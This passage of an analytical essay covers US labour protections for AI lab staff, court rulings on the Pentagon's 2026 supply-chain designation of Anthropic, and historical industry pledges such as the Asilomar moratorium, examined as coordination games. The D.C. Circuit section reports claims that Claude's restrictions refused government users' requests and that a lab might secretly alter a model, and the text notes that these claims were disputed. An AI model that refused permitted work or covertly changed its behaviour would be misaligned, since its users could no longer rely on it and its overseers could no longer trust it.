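The First Amendment restrains the government, so it doesn't stop Google or OpenAI from firing someone for signing an open letter. The main federal protection is the National Labor Relations Act, which lets employees act together for "mutual aid or protection" whether or not they have a union. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that this protection covers supporting workers at other companies and appealing to politicians. A letter signed at several labs can therefore be protected, but only if it is closely enough connected to the signers' interests as employees. The Act doesn't cover supervisors, who include many of the senior researchers a lab would most want to keep.

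Complaints about a product often fail this test. In a 1953 case, technicians in a dispute with their employer, a television company in Charlotte, North Carolina, handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its broadcasts. The leaflets didn't mention the dispute, and the Supreme Court upheld the technicians' dismissal for disloyalty. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board held that the Act didn't protect two nurses who had reported excessive heat in a nursing home, because they had acted for their patients and not for themselves.

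Staff at AI labs have a stronger case if they connect the red line to their own work. A demand not to be assigned to a project, or punished for refusing it, is about working conditions, whereas a demand that Google not sell something is about the product. The individual right of refusal that DeepMind's union members want is about working conditions. An employer could still argue that the demand's real purpose was to change whom the company sells to.

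Unions also have less freedom than individuals to put pressure on other businesses. In 1980 the American dockworkers' union told members to stop handling Soviet cargo in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that this was an illegal secondary boycott because it hurt companies that had no dispute with the union, and that the political motive did not excuse it. A US union that struck to make a lab stop working for the Pentagon could face a similar claim. In Britain, where DeepMind's researchers are organising, a strike has legal protection only if it is wholly or mainly about matters such as pay, conditions or the allocation of work.

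California adds some protection by forbidding employers to control their employees' political activities. Its 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. But SB 53 excludes risks from the federal government's "lawful activity", which is a large gap in a dispute about "any lawful use".

### One supplier, two rulings

A lab that declares a red line can at least invoke the First Amendment when the government punishes it. Anthropic did so in two courts. *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (Dorf on Law, 2026) explains that it needed two cases because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review one kind of supply chain designation, while most other claims have to start in a different court.

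| | California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A procurement law for national security systems, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
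| Was notice after the decision enough? | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had to decide whether Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for its punishment, and whether the government would have punished the company anyway. Emil Michael wrote in his memo justifying the designation that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Government lawyers argued that a quiet refusal would have led to the same result. But Lin noted that Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top secret clearance. The government also said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, so accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the supposed risk.

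Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. She also struck down Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with the company, which went far beyond choosing a supplier. She reasoned that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, presumably for other AI companies and defence contractors to see. But she wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free" to choose another vendor, so Anthropic's win did not restore its contract.

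The D.C. Circuit's majority drew a different conclusion from some of the same events. It wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin had found that one such refusal involved the ordinary commercial model, which Anthropic helped to fix, and that Dario Amodei had told the Pentagon he didn't object to the operation.

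The majority relied mainly on the wording of the 2018 law, which covers the risk that any person may "sabotage", "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny its use. Judge Gregory Katsas held that manipulation does not require a bad motive, and that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had no remote switch for Claude, but it shaped each new version in training, and the Pentagon would need new versions. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute before her.

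Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She took "manipulate", from the words around it, to mean deliberate, deceptive subversion, and thought the law didn't reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. At the May hearing she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own record points to a different kind of threat.

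Henderson's reading seems better, because every AI company shapes what its models will do. On the majority's definition, every supplier therefore "manipulates" its product, and the Secretary can choose which of them to call a risk.

### The price of a public red line

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The California record shows that more than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's actions, and that one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. After the D.C. Circuit ruled, an article by lawyers in Law360, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

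It is harder to tell how much of this harm came from refusing and how much from refusing publicly. On the D.C. Circuit's account, the refusal was enough, so a lab that quietly rejected the clause could receive the same label. On Lin's account, the public criticism provoked the punishment, but it also gave Anthropic the retaliation claim that won the case. A lab that says nothing in public may be less likely to anger officials, but it will have a harder time showing that they punished it for its views.

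Officials may also treat one red line as a sign of more to come. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, told the D.C. Circuit there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer replied that if the Pentagon didn't trust Anthropic, it could just stop buying from the company. A lab could weaken the government's argument by publishing a complete list of its limits and the procedure for changing them.

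The September ruling raises r, the penalty a lab faces for refusing alone. The majority's definition also fits labs that refuse together, so the ruling could apply to them too, though the Pentagon could hardly exclude every supplier it needs.

The ruling may not last. Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the petition as of 20 November. Morse expects the court to grant it because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. If the full court adopts Henderson's reading, a lab that refuses the Pentagon's terms could still lose its own contract, but the Pentagon could no longer use this law to shut it out of other contractors'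 defence work.

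## Industry pledges that held and industry pledges that collapsed

Drug makers, distillers and scientists have all agreed not to do certain things, usually without a government threatening to cut off their business with other companies. Their pledges therefore show more clearly than the Pentagon dispute how rivals affect one another. Seven such pledges, made or proposed between 1936 and 2020, had very different outcomes.

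Four questions help to compare these pledges: how many suppliers could break the line, how soon anyone would notice, what a lone defector would gain, and who would punish it. In the contract example, these correspond to how many rivals a lab has to trust, how long a breach would stay hidden, what the lab would get by signing alone, and how much of the cost c comes from other people.

### Promises that cost little to keep

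On 8 September 2020, the chief executives of nine companies working on Covid-19 vaccines promised to apply for approval only "after demonstrating safety and efficacy through a Phase 3 clinical study", a large late-stage trial (Dyer, BMJ, 2020). President Trump had said repeatedly that a vaccine could be ready before the November election, and RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported fears that he would push the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) into authorising one too soon. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in KFF Health News' *Rival Vaccine Makers Band Together For Safety Pledge*, called the pledge an unusual joint move among rivals.

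The pledge may have done less to prevent a dangerous race than it appears, because few of the signatories were in a position to cheat. The first company to win authorisation could expect enormous sales, but only three of the signatories' vaccine projects had reached late-stage trials (Facher, 2020): Moderna's, AstraZeneca's, and the one that Pfizer and BioNTech shared. The other five companies had no late-stage results to submit. A company that did apply early would have needed the FDA's agreement and then the trust of doctors and patients, and it could hardly have kept the application secret.

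The pledge also left the important decision to the regulator. It states that expert agencies review vaccines and determine whether they are safe and effective, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Nine Pharma CEOs Sign Pledge of Scientific Integrity for COVID-19 Vaccines*. RAPS pointed out that companies could still apply under this wording before the trials were over. In October the FDA asked for about two months of safety data on trial participants, and Pfizer's chief executive said the company therefore couldn't apply before the third week of November. Pfizer applied on 20 November because of the FDA's rule. The pledge would probably have allowed it to apply earlier.

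The nine drugmakers aimed their pledge mainly at the public, whose confidence they hoped to raise, as Michigan Public's *9 Drugmakers Sign Safety Pledge In Rush To Develop Coronavirus Vaccine* (2020) reported. The pledge may also have reassured the companies a little about one another and made it easier for the FDA's scientists to resist pressure. No evidence has emerged that any of the nine wanted to apply to the FDA early but held back because the others had promised to wait.

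Three technology companies had made promises that were similarly easy to make that June, while Americans were protesting over the police killing of George Floyd. On 8 June, IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. On 10 June, Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition software for a year. The next day, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until a federal law governed it.

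Microsoft said it had no police customers for facial recognition at the time. IBM's facial recognition business reportedly brought in little revenue, and Amazon's best-known police customer, a sheriff's office in Oregon, had been paying about $7 a month. Police could still buy from Clearview AI, NEC, Idemia and other specialists, some of which depended on police work and did not intend to give it up. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that the public might not be well served if the responsible companies left the market to those that wouldn't take a stand. This is the replacement argument, but he made it while announcing that Microsoft would stay out anyway, as a lab does when c is large compared with what it could earn.

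The protests were putting pressure on IBM, Amazon and Microsoft at once, so their three announcements, made within four days, would have come at about the same time even if each company had ignored the others. IBM's statement probably did make it more awkward for Amazon to stay silent, and Amazon's probably did the same for Microsoft, but none of them made its halt depend on what its rivals did. Amazon had hoped that a year would give Congress time to pass a law, and when Congress didn't, Amazon extended the halt indefinitely.

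IBM's 2020 promise was narrower than it sounded. In 2023, The Verge reported that IBM had signed a contract worth about $70 million to build the British government a biometrics system with facial recognition for police and immigration officials. IBM said the contract was consistent with its 2020 statement, which had ruled out "general purpose" software.

### Leaving someone else to take the blame

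Drug makers that refused to supply drugs for executions gave up very little money too. American states execute a few dozen people a year, while hospitals use the same drugs every day. In January 2011 Hospira, the only US maker of an anaesthetic that most of these states relied on for executions, stopped producing it after Italian authorities objected to that use. That December, the European Union began requiring a licence to export certain drugs that could be used in executions.

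By May 2016, more than 20 American and European companies had restricted sales of drugs for executions, some for moral reasons and some for business ones (Anchorage Daily News, *Pfizer blocks the use of its drugs in executions*, 2016). Once Pfizer joined them, all 25 FDA-approved makers of potential execution drugs had declared their opposition to that use (Dyer, *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions*, 2016). Pfizer gave up less than the headlines implied, because it had never been known to supply executions and had acquired the drugs only by buying Hospira the year before (The Intercept, *Pfizer's Death Penalty Ban Highlights the Black Market in Execution Drugs*, 2016).

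Pfizer backed its declaration with sales controls. It would sell seven drugs only to selected wholesalers and other buyers, who had to agree not to resell them to prisons for executions. Government buyers had to certify that they would use the drugs only for patients (the terms are in WGBH's *Pfizer to Stop Selling Drugs for Use in Lethal Injections* (2016)). Without such controls, a manufacturer could sincerely oppose executions and still supply drugs for them. Virginia obtained two of Mylan's drugs through a large wholesaler, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Pharmaceutical Companies Reiterate Opposition to Participating in Executions*.

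Each company that withdrew made things worse for those that hadn't. When twenty companies sell a drug, the public doesn't blame any one of them, but a sole remaining supplier will be named in the news stories and lawsuits. In *Exposing the myth of the "humane execution"*, Reprieve, a human rights group campaigning for sales controls, warned manufacturers about legal costs, damage to their reputations and the risk of becoming the states' "go-to" suppliers. Reprieve had an obvious reason to exaggerate these risks, but its argument describes the payoffs that make a promise to refuse believable in the contract example, where a lab that signs alone suffers more than one that signs alongside others. The refusals therefore changed rivals' payoffs as well as informing them.

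The states responded by hiding the names of the companies that sold them execution drugs. Texas bought from a compounding pharmacy, a business that mixes drugs to order, and fought a lawsuit that would have forced it to disclose which one. Texas had already carried out six executions in 2016 when Nonprofit Quarterly described the case that spring. A secret supplier faces almost no public blame, so secrecy lowered c again for anyone willing to sell.

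Other states authorised backup methods in case the drugs ran out: firing squads in Utah, nitrogen gas in Oklahoma and the electric chair in Tennessee, according to the Associated Press' *Pfizer says it's blocking use of drugs for lethal injections* (2016). Pfizer's decision made executions harder in the more than 20 states that used a combination of drugs but had little effect on the handful that used only one, according to Scientific American's *Pfizer Ban on Lethal Drug Sales Complicates Executions in 20 States*.

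Executions fell from 43 in 2011 to 20 in 2016. The shortage caused some of that fall, since Ohio postponed all its executions for lack of drugs, but courts and juries were also turning away from the death penalty. By 2025 the annual total was above 40 again. The big manufacturers kept their red line well, which delayed many executions, but the states eventually found ways around it.

### A ban the distillers stopped wanting

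American distillers kept spirits advertising off radio from 1936 and off television from 1948, according to the Cato Institute's *Harmonizing Alcohol Ads*, though no federal law required them to. Their trade association, the Distilled Spirits Council of the United States (DISCUS), maintained the ban, and its members kept to it for decades.

Seagram broke the ban in March 1996 with a whisky commercial on a cable channel. In June it ran the commercial on an NBC affiliate in Corpus Christi, Texas, as the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1996) reported. DISCUS dropped the ban that November. By 1998, Seagram's ads had run in 51 television markets and 119 radio markets, according to the Los Angeles Times (1998).

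A breach was easy to detect because television commercials are public and only a few large distillers could have afforded a national campaign. But DISCUS had little power to punish a member. Even under its later advertising code, its review board only "urges" a company to revise or withdraw an offending ad, according to DISCUS's *Semi-Annual Code Report* (2007).

Politicians did threaten to act. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported that Representative Joe Kennedy asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to investigate. The commission's chairman called the commercials "a troubling new development", but the FCC licensed broadcasters and didn't regulate advertising. Any new law would have applied to every distiller, so it wouldn't have punished Seagram in particular.

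Seagram's rivals didn't want to punish it either. The makers of Jack Daniel's and Smirnoff said they were inclined to end the ban, and a spokesman for one of them told the Los Angeles Times, "We favor a level playing field" (*Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey*). They meant equal treatment with beer, which had always advertised on television. Spirits sales had been falling for 15 years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads*.

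A hypothetical example shows why the competition from beer mattered so much. Suppose there are two distillers, and a television campaign costs 3 and takes sales worth 5 from the other distiller. A distiller that advertises alone gains 2. If both advertise, the sales they take from each other cancel out, and each loses the 3 it spent. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a ban leaves both better off.

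Now suppose that each campaign also takes sales worth 4 from beer. Each distiller still does better by advertising, whatever the other does, but if both advertise, each is now 1 better off than under the ban. Neither regrets that result any longer, so neither can deter the other by threatening to advertise in return. The labs' threat to retaliate on the next contract works only because they all dislike the outcome in which everybody signs.

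Seagram showed its rivals that one of them was willing to go first, and most of them seem to have been pleased. It is therefore misleading to describe Seagram as a cheat that ruined a bargain its rivals still valued. Something similar happened in Britain, where a voluntary ban on spirits commercials ended as United Distillers planned a campaign for Bell's whisky, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

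The largest American broadcasters held out longer than the distillers. Broadcasting & Cable's *Does TV need a nip?* reported that, by DISCUS's count, about 200 local television stations, 2,000 radio stations and 200 cable systems took spirits ads after 1996. The national networks still refused. NBC ran a Smirnoff commercial during "Saturday Night Live" in December 2001, but it abandoned its plans three months later under political pressure, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *NBC ditches plan to run liquor commercials*. Networks had more to lose than distillers because they held government licences, and less to gain because they had plenty of other advertisers.

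### The physicists who couldn't convince Paris

In early 1939, physicists learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released more neutrons, the process might sustain itself and perhaps power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing their results. Weart reconstructed what happened from private papers and interviews in *Scientists with a secret*.

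On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group was the only one besides Columbia University's then testing whether fission releases neutrons. Szilard said he might send a cable later if his colleagues agreed on secrecy. Two days later Enrico Fermi, Columbia's leading nuclear physicist, also wrote to Joliot-Curie. He mentioned his own work on uranium but not keeping it secret, so the French had good reason to expect him to publish. They waited some weeks for Szilard's cable, which didn't come, then announced in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

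The Columbia group had just asked a journal to hold back similar papers. On 31 March, Szilard and the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose a plan. Scientists would still send papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories that cooperated would see one another's manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, Niels Bohr agreed, and the organisers won over a rival group in Washington and the editor of the main American physics journal. The main group yet to agree was the French.

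Joliot-Curie's group had several reasons to refuse the secrecy pact. They could scarcely believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement, particularly one that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of Columbia's scientific community. Weart thinks they might have found it more plausible from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American. Their doubts were reasonable, since a single laboratory could break the secrecy by publishing. If ten laboratories each had an independent 90% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all ten would was about 35%. A group that kept quiet while another published would lose the credit, and perhaps the money it needed to develop nuclear power.

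A journalist's mistake made things worse. In February, an American news service had reported on the Washington group's work, which concerned a harmless side effect of fission. It then described the French discovery as only a confirmation of that work. The French cabled back that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". Szilard explained the mistake and added that the Washington group had promised to cooperate, but Joliot-Curie replied the same day that he wanted to publish. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official history of the bomb, attributes his refusal to a single letter in an American journal. Weart's longer list of reasons is more convincing because he had the French group's own recollections.

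This was partly an assurance game. The French feared being the only ones to keep quiet, and Szilard's messages did little to remove that fear. But Joliot-Curie also disliked secrecy on principle, thought a bomb was many years away, and expected the Germans to obtain any papers that circulated privately. He might have published even if he had been certain that everyone else would keep quiet.

Szilard believed that the Americans could still bring Joliot-Curie round by withholding their own results, because he would then be sharing his work without seeing theirs. Fermi wasn't persuaded, and Columbia published. In April, *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about it, and official research programmes followed.

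A year later the physicists succeeded. War had already stopped publication in Britain, France and Germany, so the Americans had fewer laboratories to worry about. In the spring of 1940, Columbia persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many and gave up on it. In June, two Berkeley physicists who hadn't noticed the connection between their work and fission published a discovery that pointed towards plutonium. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested.

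Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then arranged for journals to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. The committee let harmless papers through, circulated sensitive ones privately, and promised their authors eventual publication with the original date. Within weeks it had stopped all publication of sensitive American fission papers. Smyth stresses that the arrangement was purely voluntary, but a physicist who wanted to break it now needed help from an editor who had agreed to it.

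### A pause with an end in sight

*Time* magazine could find no attempt at such self-policing between 1939 and July 1974 (Time's *Doomsday*). That month Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and other leading biologists asked scientists everywhere to put off some experiments with *recombinant DNA*, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They were worried about experiments that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and about experiments that inserted genes from animal viruses. The pause was to last until scientists had judged the dangers with the help of an international conference.

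The moratorium was "universally observed", according to Berg and Singer (1995) in *The recombinant DNA controversy*. Both had helped to organise the conference, and nobody was inspecting laboratories, so they could not really have known about every experiment. But a biologist who broke the moratorium to be first with a discovery would have had to publish to get the credit, which would have revealed the breach. The same was true of physicists in 1939. Scientists can keep this sort of promise with less monitoring than companies need for a secret contract.

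Berg's group had also done more than Szilard to build support in advance. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) recounts that colleagues described the proposals at meetings in Belgium and New York State before the letter appeared, and that the audience in Belgium broadly agreed with them. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the new techniques and were among those best able to exploit them, signed the letter, so anyone deciding whether to stop could see that the leaders of the field had stopped too.

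Some Europeans were suspicious of the moratorium. One scientist heard a colleague suggest that the Americans were creating a "closed shop", in which they would go on exploring their early results while the moratorium kept everyone else out. Berg invited Europeans to help organise the conference, partly to give it some authority outside the US. The suspicion wasn't absurd. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's techniques in November 1974, halfway through the moratorium. The application didn't break the moratorium, which covered experiments, but few people in the field knew Stanford had applied.

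The scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that research should resume under strict guidelines. The pause had lasted about seven months, other experiments with recombinant DNA had continued, and nobody had to give up a discovery for good. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study of what the episode might teach people working on AI risk, adds that the field was small and had few commercial interests, and that its scientists feared outside regulation. Unlike an ordinary penalty, new laws prompted by one reckless biologist could have restricted all of them.

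In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the work in the US, made its own version of the guidelines a condition of its grants. By then several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin, which had obvious commercial value. Early in 1977, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, apparently misunderstood the rule and cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier of genetic material that the NIH had approved but not yet certified.

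Yi writes that the laboratory discovered the mistake on 4 February and kept working with the clones. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* dates the discovery to 1 March. In either case, the researcher destroyed the clones and repeated the work with a certified carrier. The laboratory's heads announced their success in May without mentioning the breach, and the university investigated only after rumours spread. The laboratory could hide its method even though the experiment's result had to be public to be worth anything.

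Binding rules backed by money therefore did not guarantee better behaviour than an unenforced request once the potential reward had grown. But the rules did influence the race. The winner, Boyer's new company Genentech, built an artificial insulin gene partly to avoid the restrictions on natural ones.

### What the pledges have in common

| Pledge and result | Who could break it | Visibility of a breach | Gain from defecting alone | Who punished a breach | What the declaration mainly did |
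|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine makers, 2020: kept | Three late-stage projects | High | Small without the FDA's approval | The FDA, doctors, patients | Accompanied a regulator |
| Execution drugs, 2011–16: makers refused, but states found substitutes | 25 approved makers, plus pharmacies | Low where states hid suppliers | Very small | Campaigners, investors, European regulators | Changed payoffs by concentrating blame |
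| Spirits advertising: kept for decades, dropped in 1996 | A few large distillers | Very high | Large | Nobody with much power | Informed rivals, until they no longer wanted the ban |
| Fission results, 1939: failed | A few laboratories, above all Paris | High, but too late | Credit and funding | Nobody | Failed to reassure Paris |
| Fission results, 1940: kept | American laboratories | High, before printing | Smaller, since authors kept their dates | Journal editors | Changed payoffs, in wartime |
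| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75: apparently kept | A small field | High on publication | A lead of some months | Colleagues, possibly funders | Informed rivals |
| Police facial recognition, 2020: largely kept, to little effect | Three large companies, plus specialists | Moderate | Small for the three | Protesters and staff | Accompanied protests and weak demand |

Whether these pledges held depended mostly on how much a participant could gain by defecting alone. Where that gain was small, companies kept their word, and they would probably have behaved much the same without a pledge. The distillers and Joliot-Curie's group had more to gain, and their agreements failed. Visibility mattered much less. Everyone could see Seagram's commercials and Joliot-Curie's papers, but seeing a breach is useful only to someone able and willing to respond to it.

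Information about rivals seems to have mattered most among the scientists. Biologists in 1974 could see that their strongest competitors had agreed to stop, whereas the French physicists in 1939 had a letter from Szilard but heard nothing from Fermi, which contradicted it. Few if any of the companies in the two 2020 pledges seem to have been waiting to learn what their rivals would do.

The pledges that held may have done so because people make promises when they have little to gain from breaking them. Microsoft had no US police departments to turn away, Pfizer had never been known to supply drugs for an execution, and five of the nine vaccine makers weren't ready to apply. Executives who expected a large profit from crossing a line would presumably not have signed. If so, the low gain caused both the pledge and the good behaviour, and the pledge may have had no effect. The 1974 moratorium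 is the best evidence against this as a general rule, because Boyer and Cohen had a lot to gain from their techniques and still signed.

Perhaps a gatekeeper matters more than the pledge. The FDA could turn away an early application, and journal editors could hold back a paper. The national networks kept spirits commercials off the air even after the distillers gave up their own ban. The biologists, though, managed without a gatekeeper for seven months. A gatekeeper also has to control every route to the market. The editor of the main American physics journal supported the 1939 plan, but he couldn't stop a French group from publishing in a British journal. Similarly, the states got around the drug manufacturers by going to a pharmacy.

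Fear may also explain why the second attempt worked. In 1939, Fermi, Bohr and the French all thought a bomb unlikely. By June 1940 the German army was overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such censorship. In the contract example, greater fear means a higher h, the harm each lab expects, which makes signing alone less attractive even if nobody has made a promise. The two fission attempts are the closest we have here to a controlled comparison, since many of the same people tried the same thing a year apart. But the war, the committee and the shorter list of laboratories all came at about the same time, so we can't tell which made the difference. Protecting authors' credit probably wasn't enough, because Szilard's 1939 plan had offered that too.

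Whether a pledge counts as held or collapsed also depends on when it is judged. The distillers' ban on television advertising counts as a collapse, but it lasted 48 years, while the biologists had to keep their pledge for only seven months. A historian writing in 1990 would have called the distillers' ban one of the most durable voluntary agreements in American business.

These seven cases don't give a success rate for industry pledges. They are well known because something dramatic happened to them, and a different seven could easily point the other way. Even with a random sample of seven pledges, five of which held, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 29% to 96%. The cases also don't include a buyer who could punish refusal across a supplier's whole business, as the Pentagon tried to do in 2026. Nor can anyone count the agreements that executives discussed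 in private and dropped because one of them wouldn't join, since these were never announced.
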